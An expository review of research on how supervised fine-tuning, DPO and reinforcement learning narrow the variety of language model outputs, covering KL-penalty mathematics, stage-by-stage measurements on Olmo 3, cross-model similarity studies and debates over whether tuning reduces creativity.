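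Researchers have often blamed the narrowing on the direction of the KL divergence. Developers usually average over the tuned model's answers, but they can instead average over the reference model's, which supposedly preserves more variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum can be varied or concentrated with either direction, depending mainly on τ and on how rewards compare with the reference probabilities.

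These enormous ratios describe the goal of training, but real runs stop well short of it. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the τ at which the ideal formula reaches a given accuracy when every answer scores 0 or 1. A model that is right half the time before tuning would be right 90% of the time after tuning at τ = 0.45. A τ of 0.001 would make wrong answers so rare that nobody would ever see one, yet tuned models still give wrong answers. The numbers also depend on the units of reward, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ.

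### Majorities that take almost everything

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, ask what happens when raters disagree about which of two answers is better. If 60% prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry formula sets the reward gap at log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Tuning then multiplies the odds of A by (0.6/0.4)^(1/τ), which is about 58 when τ = 0.1. A model that was equally likely to give A or B before tuning would then give A about 98% of the time.

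The table shows the share of the tuned model's answers that are A when tuning again starts from an indifferent reference model. According to Slocum and colleagues, τ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1.

| Raters who prefer A | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

At τ = 1, the model gives each answer in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it. At lower values, it gives the majority's answer far more often than that. A reference model that favoured B could offset this, but if 60% of raters prefer A and τ = 0.1, the reference model would have to give B 58 times as often as A for the tuned model to give both equally often.

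Whether this amplification is harmful depends on why the raters disagreed. If 60% of people always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, as might happen with a political question, tuning nearly eliminates an answer that many people want. If everyone would prefer A after careful thought and the 40% of choices for B were careless, the amplification removes errors, much as a majority vote does. Slocum and colleagues also make this point, noting that raters disagreed about 37% of the time in their training data, HH-RLHF, and that much of this may be noise. Bradley–Terry uses only how often each answer won, so a reward model would score the answers the same way in both cases.

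Slocum and colleagues suggest that a tuned model would choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time even when people have no strong preference between them. If the rewards were exactly equal, the formula would leave both words as common as before. But a reward model trained on noisy choices will seldom score two words exactly the same, and at the lowest τ in the range, a 51% preference for one word would put it in 98% of answers. At τ = 0.1, the same preference would leave both words in regular use.

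They attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, which is slightly misleading, because removing the penalty would make the loss worse. Their objection is that τ does two jobs. The penalty can be split as

$$-\tau\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = \tau\,H(p) + \tau\sum_y p(y)\log p_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

so it rewards entropy and also rewards text that the reference model finds probable. A developer who raises τ to recover variety therefore also pulls the model back towards the reference model's habits, including those that tuning was supposed to correct.

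### Narrowing among equally good answers

With verifiable rewards, many different answers can earn the same score, and the ideal formula keeps those answers in the ratio they had before training, at any τ. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity because training never makes rarer correct solutions more common relative to the others, but the mix of correct solutions doesn't narrow.

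In their experiment, they trained a language model with three billion parameters to output either 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The ideal formula predicts that outcome only if the starting model almost never wrote 2. Otherwise, the training process must have added to the imbalance.

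Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe one way this could happen. They consider a model with an adjustable score for each answer, trained by gradient ascent on average reward alone. The scores determine the probabilities, and a common answer has a stronger effect on the average reward, so its score moves further at each step. Sinha and colleagues show that

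$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i\,a_i - p_j\,a_j$$

where the advantage a is the answer's reward minus the current average. Two correct answers have the same advantage, so whichever is more common pulls ahead.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and a wrong answer the remaining 40%. Once training has raised its accuracy to 99%, the correct answers have shares of 66% and 33% under the ideal formula, which preserves their original ratio of 2 to 1. Under this kind of gradient ascent, they have shares of about 88% and 11%, a ratio of roughly 8 to 1.

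Sinha and colleagues call the eventual collapse inevitable, but a run may end long before one answer takes over. A correct answer's advantage equals the share of wrong answers, so the effect weakens as the model improves. Their equation is also for training without a KL penalty. A penalty pulls the answers back towards their original ratio, although a weak one does so slowly.

The effect also depends on how each training step is computed. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that ordinary gradient ascent on such scores resembles the replicator equation but doesn't quite match it. Natural gradient ascent, which measures a step by how much the probabilities change, matches the equation exactly and so preserves the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded answers.

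Even if training has no systematic bias towards common answers, chance can eliminate some answers. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a model in which GRPO preserves the ratio between equally correct answers on average. But each update uses only a small sample, so the answers' shares fluctuate randomly, and an answer whose share reaches zero can't recover. This resembles genetic drift, which eventually leaves only one of several equally good gene variants. Rad and colleagues make the same comparison and note that the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the number of answers sampled per prompt.

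Chance and the advantage of common answers can reinforce each other. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, simulated GRPO without a KL penalty on a small set of outputs, some of them correct. When all outputs started out equally likely, the correct one that happened to appear most often in early samples displaced the others. Which one this was depended on chance, so neither a preference nor the reference model could explain it.

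Algorithm settings unrelated to reward also affect entropy. PPO and GRPO both limit, or clip, how far one update can change a probability. In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that clipping updates for above-average answers lowers entropy, while clipping updates for below-average answers raises it.

A model may also give a narrower range of answers because it can't represent the varied distribution that would be optimal. Dymetman shows that as τ approaches zero with rewards of 0 and 1, the ideal distribution approaches the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. He then trained a tiny model on three-symbol sequences of 0s, 1s and 2s, which were valid if the first and last symbols matched. The model chose each symbol based only on the one before it, so its choice of the last symbol couldn't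 depend directly on the first. It could guarantee a match by repeating one symbol, and at λ = 5 the sequences 000, 111 and 222 made up 97% of its output. At λ = 100, 000 alone made up 99.6%, and the model's entropy was 0.04, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered reference model.

The model's short memory doesn't fully explain that result. The model could have divided its output among 000, 111 and 222, keeping every output valid with a smaller KL penalty. Gradient ascent must therefore have settled on a solution that scored worse on the objective it was maximizing. Dymetman reports that a version with full memory also collapsed at high pressure.

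Exact ties probably matter less in preference tuning, because a reward model gives almost every answer a slightly different score. The amplification of small differences in reward should matter more, along with any reward for typical text.

DPO can also fail in a way that doesn't involve selection among answers. *ECHO* (2026) traced cases of vocabulary collapse during preference optimisation to a shift in the model's final internal state. The shift was nearly the same for chosen and rejected answers and at every position in the text. DPO trains on the difference between chosen and rejected answers, so it hardly penalises a shift that both share. Once the shift is large enough, it makes one token more likely than the words that would normally come next. The affected models still ranked new pairs of answers well, but runs with higher ranking accuracy tended to get lower scores from an outside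 judge (correlation −0.78).

### Possible answers that nobody sees

Preference tuning with a KL penalty can make an answer so unlikely that no user ever sees it, even though the penalty never removes the answer entirely. Under the ideal formula, anything the reference model could say keeps some probability, however small τ is.

The penalty for near-total collapse is also small. If a model always gives one kind of answer that the reference model gave once in a million tries, the KL divergence is log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. At τ = 0.001, this reduces the reward by 0.014 points. When a correct answer earns a full point, any gain in accuracy above about 1.4 percentage points outweighs the penalty.

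Rare answers are also hard to recover during training, because only sampled answers earn rewards. Lochab and colleagues put the threshold for this difficulty at a probability of about one in K, where K is the number of samples per prompt. With eight samples, an answer with a probability of one in a thousand appears in fewer than 1% of batches. In the other batches, it tends to lose probability whenever the answers that did appear gain some.

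After preference tuning, asking a model for a list of answers can bring back some of the rare ones. Sampling more randomly is less effective because it makes unlikely words more probable whether or not they make sense. Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-tuned model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. With ordinary sampling, the doctor was repeatedly called Amelia. When they raised the sampling temperature to 1.4, the stories varied more, but one broke down into fragments of computer code.

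## How much diversity is lost, and at which stage of training?

The ideal formula gives the exact entropy when there are four kinds of answer, but nobody can list every story a language model might write, so researchers sample a few answers to each prompt and score how much they differ. In the most detailed study so far, finished models kept a little over a third of their base model's variety. Most of the loss happened before preference tuning began.

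### Measuring variety

The simplest measure, lexical diversity, counts the different word sequences in a set of answers, usually one to five words long, and corrects for the answers' length. Semantic diversity compares meanings. A program converts each answer into an embedding, and the score is one minus the average similarity between pairs of answers. It is 0 if the answers all mean the same thing and close to 1 if they have little in common. For logical diversity, a model trained to recognise implication and contradiction compares sentences from different answers, and a score above 1 means contradictions outweigh implications.

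These measures can give different results. "Time is a river that carries us all" and "the years flow past like water" share almost no words and express one idea, so they add to lexical diversity but little to semantic diversity. "The bridge opened in 1912" and "the bridge did not open in 1912" contradict each other, yet they use nearly the same words and probably have similar embeddings.

Average distance also does not show how the answers are grouped. If 16 answers were eight copies of one story and eight copies of a completely different one, their semantic diversity would be 0.53, because 64 of the 120 possible pairs differ completely and the other 56 are identical. Sixteen different stories would get the same score if every pair were 0.53 apart. The Vendi score, which converts the similarities into an effective number of different answers, would be 2 for the copied stories and about 7.7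 for the sixteen different ones.

The measured loss of diversity can depend on whether one looks at single tokens or whole answers. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that supervised and reward-based training affected the variety of next-token predictions differently from the variety of complete outputs.

### An early comparison of two stages

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, provided the best-known early evidence that RLHF makes answers less varied. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts, then tuned it with PPO at a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. They also tested models that other researchers had trained to follow general instructions. They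 sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts.

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF produced substantially less varied answers to a single prompt than supervised fine-tuning did. On some measures, answers to different prompts also became more alike. They described the result as a trade-off because the RLHF models gave better answers, and their advantage grew on prompts unlike those in training. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also reported that entropy fell continuously during RLHF.

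A comparison that starts from the supervised model leaves out any diversity already lost in supervised fine-tuning. The drop in Tulu 3's diversity reported in *Verbalized Sampling* covers both supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so it can't show how much each stage contributed.

### Three routes from one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Constantinos Karouzos, Xingwei Tan and Nikolaos Aletras, measures each stage separately. The researchers used Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and a copy of the model after every stage. They compared 13 versions with seven billion parameters, all descended from one base model by three routes:

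- **Think** writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its supervised stage used about 2.3 million examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO on about 200,000 pairs followed, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.
- **Instruct** answers directly. It went through the same kinds of stage, but its 2.2 million supervised examples came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
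- **RL-Zero** skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Its six versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The researchers tested the models on 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and removed any written-out reasoning before scoring. The table gives the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, in percentage points, with the base model's level as 100%.

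| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The supervised stage in the Instruct row started from the Think model after its supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model. Diversity had already fallen to 38% of the base level by then. Training on the broader examples raised it to 62%, so the row's figure of −38 combines a loss of 62 points with a gain of 24. DPO then lowered diversity to 39%, removing nearly all of that gain, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 34%.

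DPO removed less diversity from Think than from Instruct, partly because Think had less remaining. But DPO also removed a smaller share of what remained, about 11% in Think compared with about 37% in Instruct. The two routes used different preference pairs, and the study can't separate the effect of the pairs from that of the starting model.

DPO's effects also varied greatly between tasks. In Instruct, it lowered diversity by 63 points on a test of predicting program output and by 53 points on news summaries, but by only 2 points on a set of difficult user requests. On school mathematics it raised diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37.

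RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards need not narrow a model's answers much. But most of these models improved little, and a model that training has barely changed will keep most of its variety. On school mathematics they were right 50–61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The version rewarded for following formatting instructions is better evidence, because its success rate on a test of such instructions rose from 45% to 60% while its answers to that test became slightly more varied.

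The researchers also checked two other possible causes. They had sampled the base model at a lower temperature than its developers recommend, but this reduced its semantic diversity by only 11%. They then blocked Think from writing out its reasoning, in case the format was making its answers alike. Diversity hardly changed on most tasks, and they concluded that training had narrowed the model itself. In their figures, however, blocking the reasoning roughly doubled diversity on the three summarisation tasks, while greatly reducing quality.

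### Better stories, fewer kinds

For the story-writing task, a language model judged each tuned model's stories against the base model's.

| Model | Semantic diversity | Effective number of stories, out of 16 | Wins against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.54 | 6.9 | – |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.24 | 2.9 | 97% |
| Think, after DPO | 0.21 | 2.6 | 98% |
| Think, final | 0.20 | 2.6 | 97% |
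| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.28 | 3.2 | 93% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.23 | 2.8 | 97% |
| Instruct, final | 0.20 | 2.6 | 97% |
| RL-Zero, six versions | 0.52–0.55 | 6.7–7.0 | 49–55% |

Both finished models lost about 63% of the base model's semantic diversity and won more than 97% of comparisons against it. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the loss and nearly all of the improvement. A base model is easy to beat, however, because it hasn't learned to treat a prompt as a request for a story.

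Over the same stages, the lexical score for stories rose from 0.23 to about 0.80, probably in part because base models often get stuck repeating a phrase, which lowers their count of distinct sequences. Tuned models used more varied wording for a smaller range of stories, so measuring only vocabulary would make it seem that training had made the stories much more diverse. The logical score for Think barely changed, from 1.16 to 1.12, so its stories still made incompatible claims about what happened.

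### Removing errors or losing alternatives

Some loss of diversity is desirable. If a model gives ten different wrong answers to a sum, training it to give the right one makes its answers more alike. To estimate how much of the loss came from removing errors, the researchers took six tasks whose answers could be checked automatically and also measured diversity among the correct answers only. Any loss that remained couldn't be due to the removal of errors.

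The results varied widely by task. When only correct answers were compared, an estimated 83% of the narrowing remained for following formatting instructions and 57–64% for mathematics. In programming, 38% remained on one test and under 10% on another, so most of the variety lost on the second test was among programs that didn't work.

Correct answers that differ from one another are also useful. A common way to improve accuracy is voting, which means sampling several solutions and taking the most frequent answer. On school mathematics, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but Think's by only 0.4 points. Think was already right 93% of the time and had less room to improve, so a comparison at equal accuracy is fairer. On algebra problems, one RL-Zero version and the Think model without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. Voting raised accuracy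 by 15 points for the RL-Zero version, whose correct answers were twice as diverse, and by 7 points for Think without its reasoning.

No automatic check can separate good stories from bad ones in this way. A base model's off-topic stories count toward its measured diversity, so the 63% loss in story-writing probably includes some stories that weren't worth keeping.

### Imitation brings in outside text

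The covariance rule describes how a reward changes the proportions of answers that a model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to match the distribution of example answers that somebody else wrote, whatever the model said before. Similarly, if a breeder replaces most of her flock with birds from two other farms, the variety of the new flock depends mainly on those farms and little on her own preferences for eggs or plumage.

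The large fall in diversity during Think's supervised stage therefore fits another of the four explanations, that a stage of training other than preference tuning caused the loss. It is not evidence that raters liked typical answers, or that a weak KL penalty amplified a small preference. If we compare only a base model with a finished chatbot, we wrongly attribute all of this loss to preference selection.

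Preference tuning could still have contributed indirectly to the loss of diversity. The teacher models had their own training, which for DeepSeek-R1 included some preference tuning. If preference tuning had narrowed a teacher's range of answers, a student that imitated those answers would have learned the narrower range without any preference tuning of its own.

The number of teachers is also only a plausible explanation. Think's supervised examples differed from Instruct's in content and format as well as source, and nobody trained two otherwise identical models, one on examples from two teachers and the other on examples from ten. The length of training matters too. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared moderate with excessive supervised fine-tuning. Before any reinforcement learning, the longer training reduced the average entropy of next-token predictions from 0.184 to 0.024. Accuracy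 on a mathematics test rose only from 15.2% to 15.8%, and the gain from making several attempts fell from 15.3 to 11.2 points.

Preference tuning can have a large effect when the supervised stage leaves plenty of variety. The same three researchers had shown this a few months earlier in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). They trained models on one kind of text, such as Reddit posts, and tested them on another, such as news articles. Summaries from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had a semantic diversity of 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning on Reddit summaries, and 0.24 after DPO on human preferences between such summaries. This comparison isolates the effect of preference tuning much better than any comparison with a base model.

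Karouzos and colleagues then adapted the model to news. A larger teacher model summarized each article, and the preference pairs ranked its summary above the original human one. Training with DPO and similar methods that learn from a fixed set of pairs raised the model's win rate against human summaries on news (from 58% to 79% for DPO) but reduced semantic diversity to 0.07–0.08. The summaries followed a template that began "The article discusses" and went on to what the author argues or advises.

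An exact search found this pattern in about 10% of the student's summaries, 10.5% of the teacher's, and 0.2% of the human ones. The close match between student and teacher suggests that the student copied the pattern. If selection had amplified it, it should have been more common in the student's summaries than in the teacher's. Preference tuning can therefore work partly by imitation when the preferred answers come from outside the model.

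PPO and GRPO, which train a model on answers it writes itself, preserved more variety in the same setting, with scores of 0.22 and 0.25. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that exploration and the KL penalty kept the model from settling on the teacher's template, but they did not test the two separately.

The 2023 results also fit this pattern. According to Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the RLHF models in that study lost variety in summarisation but showed no meaningful difference in instruction following. The summarisation model was first trained to imitate thousands of Reddit users, while the instruction-following model was trained to imitate a single OpenAI model. There may have been little variety left for RLHF to remove from the instruction-following model, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

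### How varied should the answers be?

A base model is a questionable standard, because its variety includes errors and digressions. Skobelev and colleagues compared models with people instead. Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical:

$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

If people split evenly between two options on a survey, two of them chosen at random agree half the time. A model that chose one option 80% of the time would agree with itself in 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of pairs of answers. Dividing 68% by 50% gives a ratio of 1.36. A ratio above 1 means that the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 that it is too varied.

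The researchers asked four small instruction-tuned models to answer questions from three large opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups would. Three of the models were too uniform on every survey, with median ratios from 1.6 to 2.9. For programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of the models' programs with that of human solutions, using average similarity instead of exact matches. Here two models were too uniform and two were too varied, with ratios between 0.74 and 1.64. Some of the excess variety may have been errors, since the human programs had all passed the tests and the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

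Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the models towards the human level from both directions. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, the median ratios of all four models on all three surveys were within 10% of 1. A proof in the paper explains why this should happen with enough data:

$$|C(p_{\text{human}}) - C(p_{\text{model}})| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}(p_{\text{human}}\,\|\,p_{\text{model}})}$$

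Supervised fine-tuning on human answers reduces this KL divergence. Once it falls to 0.01, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. The KL penalty in preference tuning does not guarantee this, because it measures distance from the reference model, whose answers may be more or less varied than human ones.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can make a model's answers less diverse. The model that began closest to the human level became much too uniform early in fine-tuning, reaching a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before it recovered. A model can also match the human ratio without matching human opinions, because a model that picks one option 80% of the time gets the same score as one that picks the opposite option 80% of the time.

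Imitation therefore does not inherently narrow a model's answers in the long run. It narrowed Olmo 3's answers when the examples came from two teachers, but restored variety in the survey models when they came from thousands of people.

### Similarity between models

Different models can also give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers to each request from every model. Within a single model, the average similarity between the embeddings of answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

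These similarity scores need a baseline. Answers to unrelated requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, selected pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20–32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request explains much of the measured similarity but not all of it. Neither study collected answers from people, who may also repeat one another.

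Jiang and colleagues described two main groups of metaphors for time, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 750 new answers from 15 models and found that about 80% used a river. Some answers offered several comparisons, and sculptors (18%) and pickpockets (16%) were more common than weavers (14%). In the original study's data, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it exaggerates how uniform the models are in general.

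The models' agreement on the river metaphor still suggests a shared influence, such as the same pretraining text, the same teachers or raters with similar tastes. If chance during training had determined each model's most common metaphor, different models should have settled on different ones. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and contamination with other models' output as possibilities. Distinguishing these would require testing earlier versions of each model on the same requests, to see whether the base models already used the river metaphor most often.

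## Does preference tuning make models less creative?

The claim that tuning makes models less creative can mean that single answers become less original, that a set of answers becomes more alike (for example, many of them compare time to a river), or that people who write with a model produce more similar work. Strong evidence shows that sets of answers become more alike. Whether single answers become less original depends on how one measures originality. Studies of people writing with a model mostly measure the effect of using a model at all, and seldom the effect of tuning it.

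Researchers sometimes conflate a loss of variety across a model's outputs with a loss of originality in each output. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) compared Llama 2 base models with their tuned versions, partly by having them invent customers and product reviews, and concluded that RLHF may reduce a model's creative potential. But it defined creativity as variety across outputs, so its results don't show whether any one review was less original.

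### Scoring originality

Researchers score originality by counting phrases that don't appear in a large body of existing text, asking people which of two works is more original, or calculating how improbable the text is under a language model (its surprise, the opposite of typicality). Each method can mislead, because an old idea in new words scores well on the phrase count, a reader may not recognise a borrowed line, and nonsense scores high on surprise.

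Language models can fail completely at judging creativity. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* gave seven small models pairs of texts, each a story and the same words in random order. When asked which was better, every model chose the real story at least 88% of the time. When asked which was more creative, the two base models still did so, but none of the five tuned models chose the real story more than 48% of the time. One chose the scrambled words in 87% of pairs, perhaps because it took "creative" to mean "unusual". Larger judges may do better, but a creativity score from a model needs a check like this.

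### Single poems and stories

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares poems by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and two tuned versions of it, Meta's own and Tulu 3. Each model wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics, such as coffee and sleep. Crowd workers saw two poems at a time and, in separate rounds, picked the more original, the more pleasant or the one they preferred. The table shows how many of the four topics each model won with its best poem.

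| Model | Most original | Most pleasant | Most preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's tuned version | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model's winning coffee poem is about neurotransmitters going insane, while a Tulu 3 poem calls coffee "a soothing friend". If the three models were equally original, the base model would have a 1 in 81 chance of winning all four topics. However, a contest for the best of 15 poems favours a model with uneven output. People liked the base model's typical poem least, with a median rank of 10.5 out of 15, even though one of its poems was the favourite on its topic. The comparison also combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning.

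Counts of new phrases have given mixed results. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024) searched web text for matches to what models wrote. Models' scores on its Creativity Index were 30.1% lower after RLHF when only exact matches counted, but 8.9% lower when passages with similar meanings also counted. Tuning therefore seems to have affected wording more than content.

*Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead compared each model's output with its own training data, and found that tuning increased originality. When the models wrote lines of poetry to instructions, 41% of the five-word sequences from the base model, OLMo-7B, were absent from its training data, compared with 71% for the tuned version. The average quality score, which GPT-4o assigned on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.39 to 0.62. Both measures also rose for story endings and puzzles about unusual uses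 of everyday objects, although originality rose much less. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the choice of reference text explains the conflict with the Creativity Index. They had only one pair of models to compare, so the result may not hold for others.

Measures of surprise mostly suggest a loss of creativity, but *Is the Judge Its Twin?* traces the drop in surprise to supervised fine-tuning rather than preference tuning. Two model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, each wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts after every training stage, and the other family's base model scored how surprising the stories were. After supervised fine-tuning, the stories were 9% less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 25% less for Zephyr. After DPO, the preference-tuning stage, the figures were 7% and 24%.

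DPO did bring each model family's writing closer to a house style. Relative to the OLMo-2 base model, the fully trained OLMo-2 model assigned much higher likelihood to stories written after DPO than to those written after supervised fine-tuning. About two-thirds of OLMo-2's change across all its training stages was specific to its family, and the rest was a general chatbot style that Zephyr's trained model also scored as more likely.

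Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the beginnings of published stories and had them write the next sentence. Each model then scored how surprising its own sentence and the author's were. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the author's sentence was 2.1 to 2.3 times as surprising as a base model's and up to 3.9 times as surprising as a tuned model's. Tuning made almost no difference in two model families, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small.

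A model predicts its own writing well, so these ratios exaggerate the distance between models and authors. Sui therefore gives more weight to a measure of how much the story so far helps to predict the next sentence. On that measure, the gap between models and authors widened with tuning in 7 of 11 pairs of models, narrowed in 3 and stayed the same in 1. Tuning still tends to widen the gap, but much less uniformly than the surprise ratios suggest.

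### Sets of answers

Some requests have no best answer, so an ideal model would spread its answers evenly. When West and Potts asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models' answers were fairly even, but the tuned versions gave 7 far too often, as people tend to do.

The models also played hide-and-seek against a program that had access to each model's probabilities and always searched the most likely hiding place. A player who hid at random would escape in about 86% of rounds. The 70-billion-parameter base model escaped in 75.5%. The Tulu 3 version escaped in 53.1% after supervised fine-tuning and in 34.9% after DPO. Preference tuning therefore made the model more predictable, after supervised fine-tuning had already done so to a similar degree.

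For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave 1,100 requests to 20 tuned models and sampled ten answers to each request from each model. They counted two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so the same story with new character names didn't count as different. A classifier applied this rule and agreed with human labels roughly three-quarters of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave an average of 1.8 different answers out of ten, GPT-4o gave 2.9, and the tiny Llama 3.2 1B gave 6.7. Larger models were usually less varied than smaller ones from the same family.

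GPT-4o suggested Silver Mist or Silvermist in three of five tries when asked to name a dappled-grey filly. Eight of the researchers each suggested a different name, including Oolong and Greg. These eight also gave more varied answers than leading models did on a set of 100 requests, although the models' answers were about as varied when the models could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one.

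*NoveltyBench* includes no base models, so it can't show that tuning caused the repetition. A group of people is also a questionable standard for a single model. As the paper points out, one person asked repeatedly for the best car will probably keep giving the same answer. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) also compared models with groups of people. Stories by ten models were more similar to one another than human stories were, and raising the sampling temperature did little to change this.

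Comparing training stages gives better evidence about the cause. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) followed one model's fiction from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and reports that post-training reduced its variation in theme, emotion and style. In the Olmo 3 stories, most of the loss of variety came from supervised fine-tuning.

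### Counting only the good answers

Varied answers are of little use if they are bad. Llama 3.2 1B gave more than twice as many different answers as GPT-4o on *NoveltyBench*, but scored lower on a measure that combines variety with quality (2.8 against 3.3 out of 10).

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that tuned models come out ahead once quality counts. For stories, they had a language model score the quality of each one, from 0 to 1, and the similarity of each pair. The effective difference between stories *a* and *b* is then

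$$d(a,b) = \text{quality}(a) \times \text{quality}(b) \times (1 - \text{similarity}(a,b))$$

Suppose one model's stories have a quality of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.2, and another's have a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.6. The first model's stories differ twice as much, but their effective difference is 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the second model. In the actual results, preference-tuned models likewise wrote stories that were much more alike than those from models with only supervised fine-tuning, but their diversity was higher once the quality scores were included.

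Shypula and colleagues gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks, sampled 32 programs for each, and treated two programs as the same if they produced the same outputs. Preference-tuned models produced more distinct working programs per 32 tries because far more of their programs worked. But among the working programs alone, duplicates were more common than after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers didn't make the same check for stories, where quality has no clear cut-off.

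Someone who samples 32 stories and keeps the best few will probably do better with a tuned model, but if a thousand people each take the first good story it writes, their stories will repeat each other more than they would with an untuned model.

### Writing with a model

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) summarises the best-known study of co-writing, Doshi and Hauser (2024), which found that writers who received ideas from generative AI wrote stories that seemed more creative individually but were more similar to one another.

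That result concerns the use of a model, not its training. Padmakumar and He (2024) came closer to testing the effect of tuning. As Shypula and colleagues describe that study, essays people wrote with help from an RLHF-tuned model were less diverse than those written with help from a base model. But the tuned model had probably also gone through supervised fine-tuning. People may also accept more suggestions from a model that makes better ones, which would make their essays more alike even if the suggestions were equally varied.

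Later work has mostly supported the finding that help from a model makes writing more alike. Sui cites a second study from 2024, by Barrett Anderson and colleagues, in which such help also made content less diverse. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) reported that AI suggestions pushed writing towards Western styles.

*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* compared the sentences in a text that models and people consider important. The models agreed with one another several times more than they agreed with readers. Writers who ask several models what to cut may therefore get much the same advice from each.

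### Why might originality fall?

Raters may dislike originality itself, or they may dislike errors that often come with it. Strong selection could also concentrate answers on a few kinds, even if both dislikes are weak.

The poetry contests provide little evidence that people directly dislike originality. Among the 15 poems on each topic, originality had a rank correlation with preference that averaged −0.08 across the four topics, compared with 0.34 for pleasantness. With only four topics, −0.08 is indistinguishable from zero. But even a correlation this weak could matter under strong selection. If both correlations held among one model's answers, rewards had a standard deviation of one point, and everything followed a bell curve, the covariance rule implies that tuning at λ = 5 would lower average originality by 0.4 standard deviations and raise average pleasantness by 1.7.

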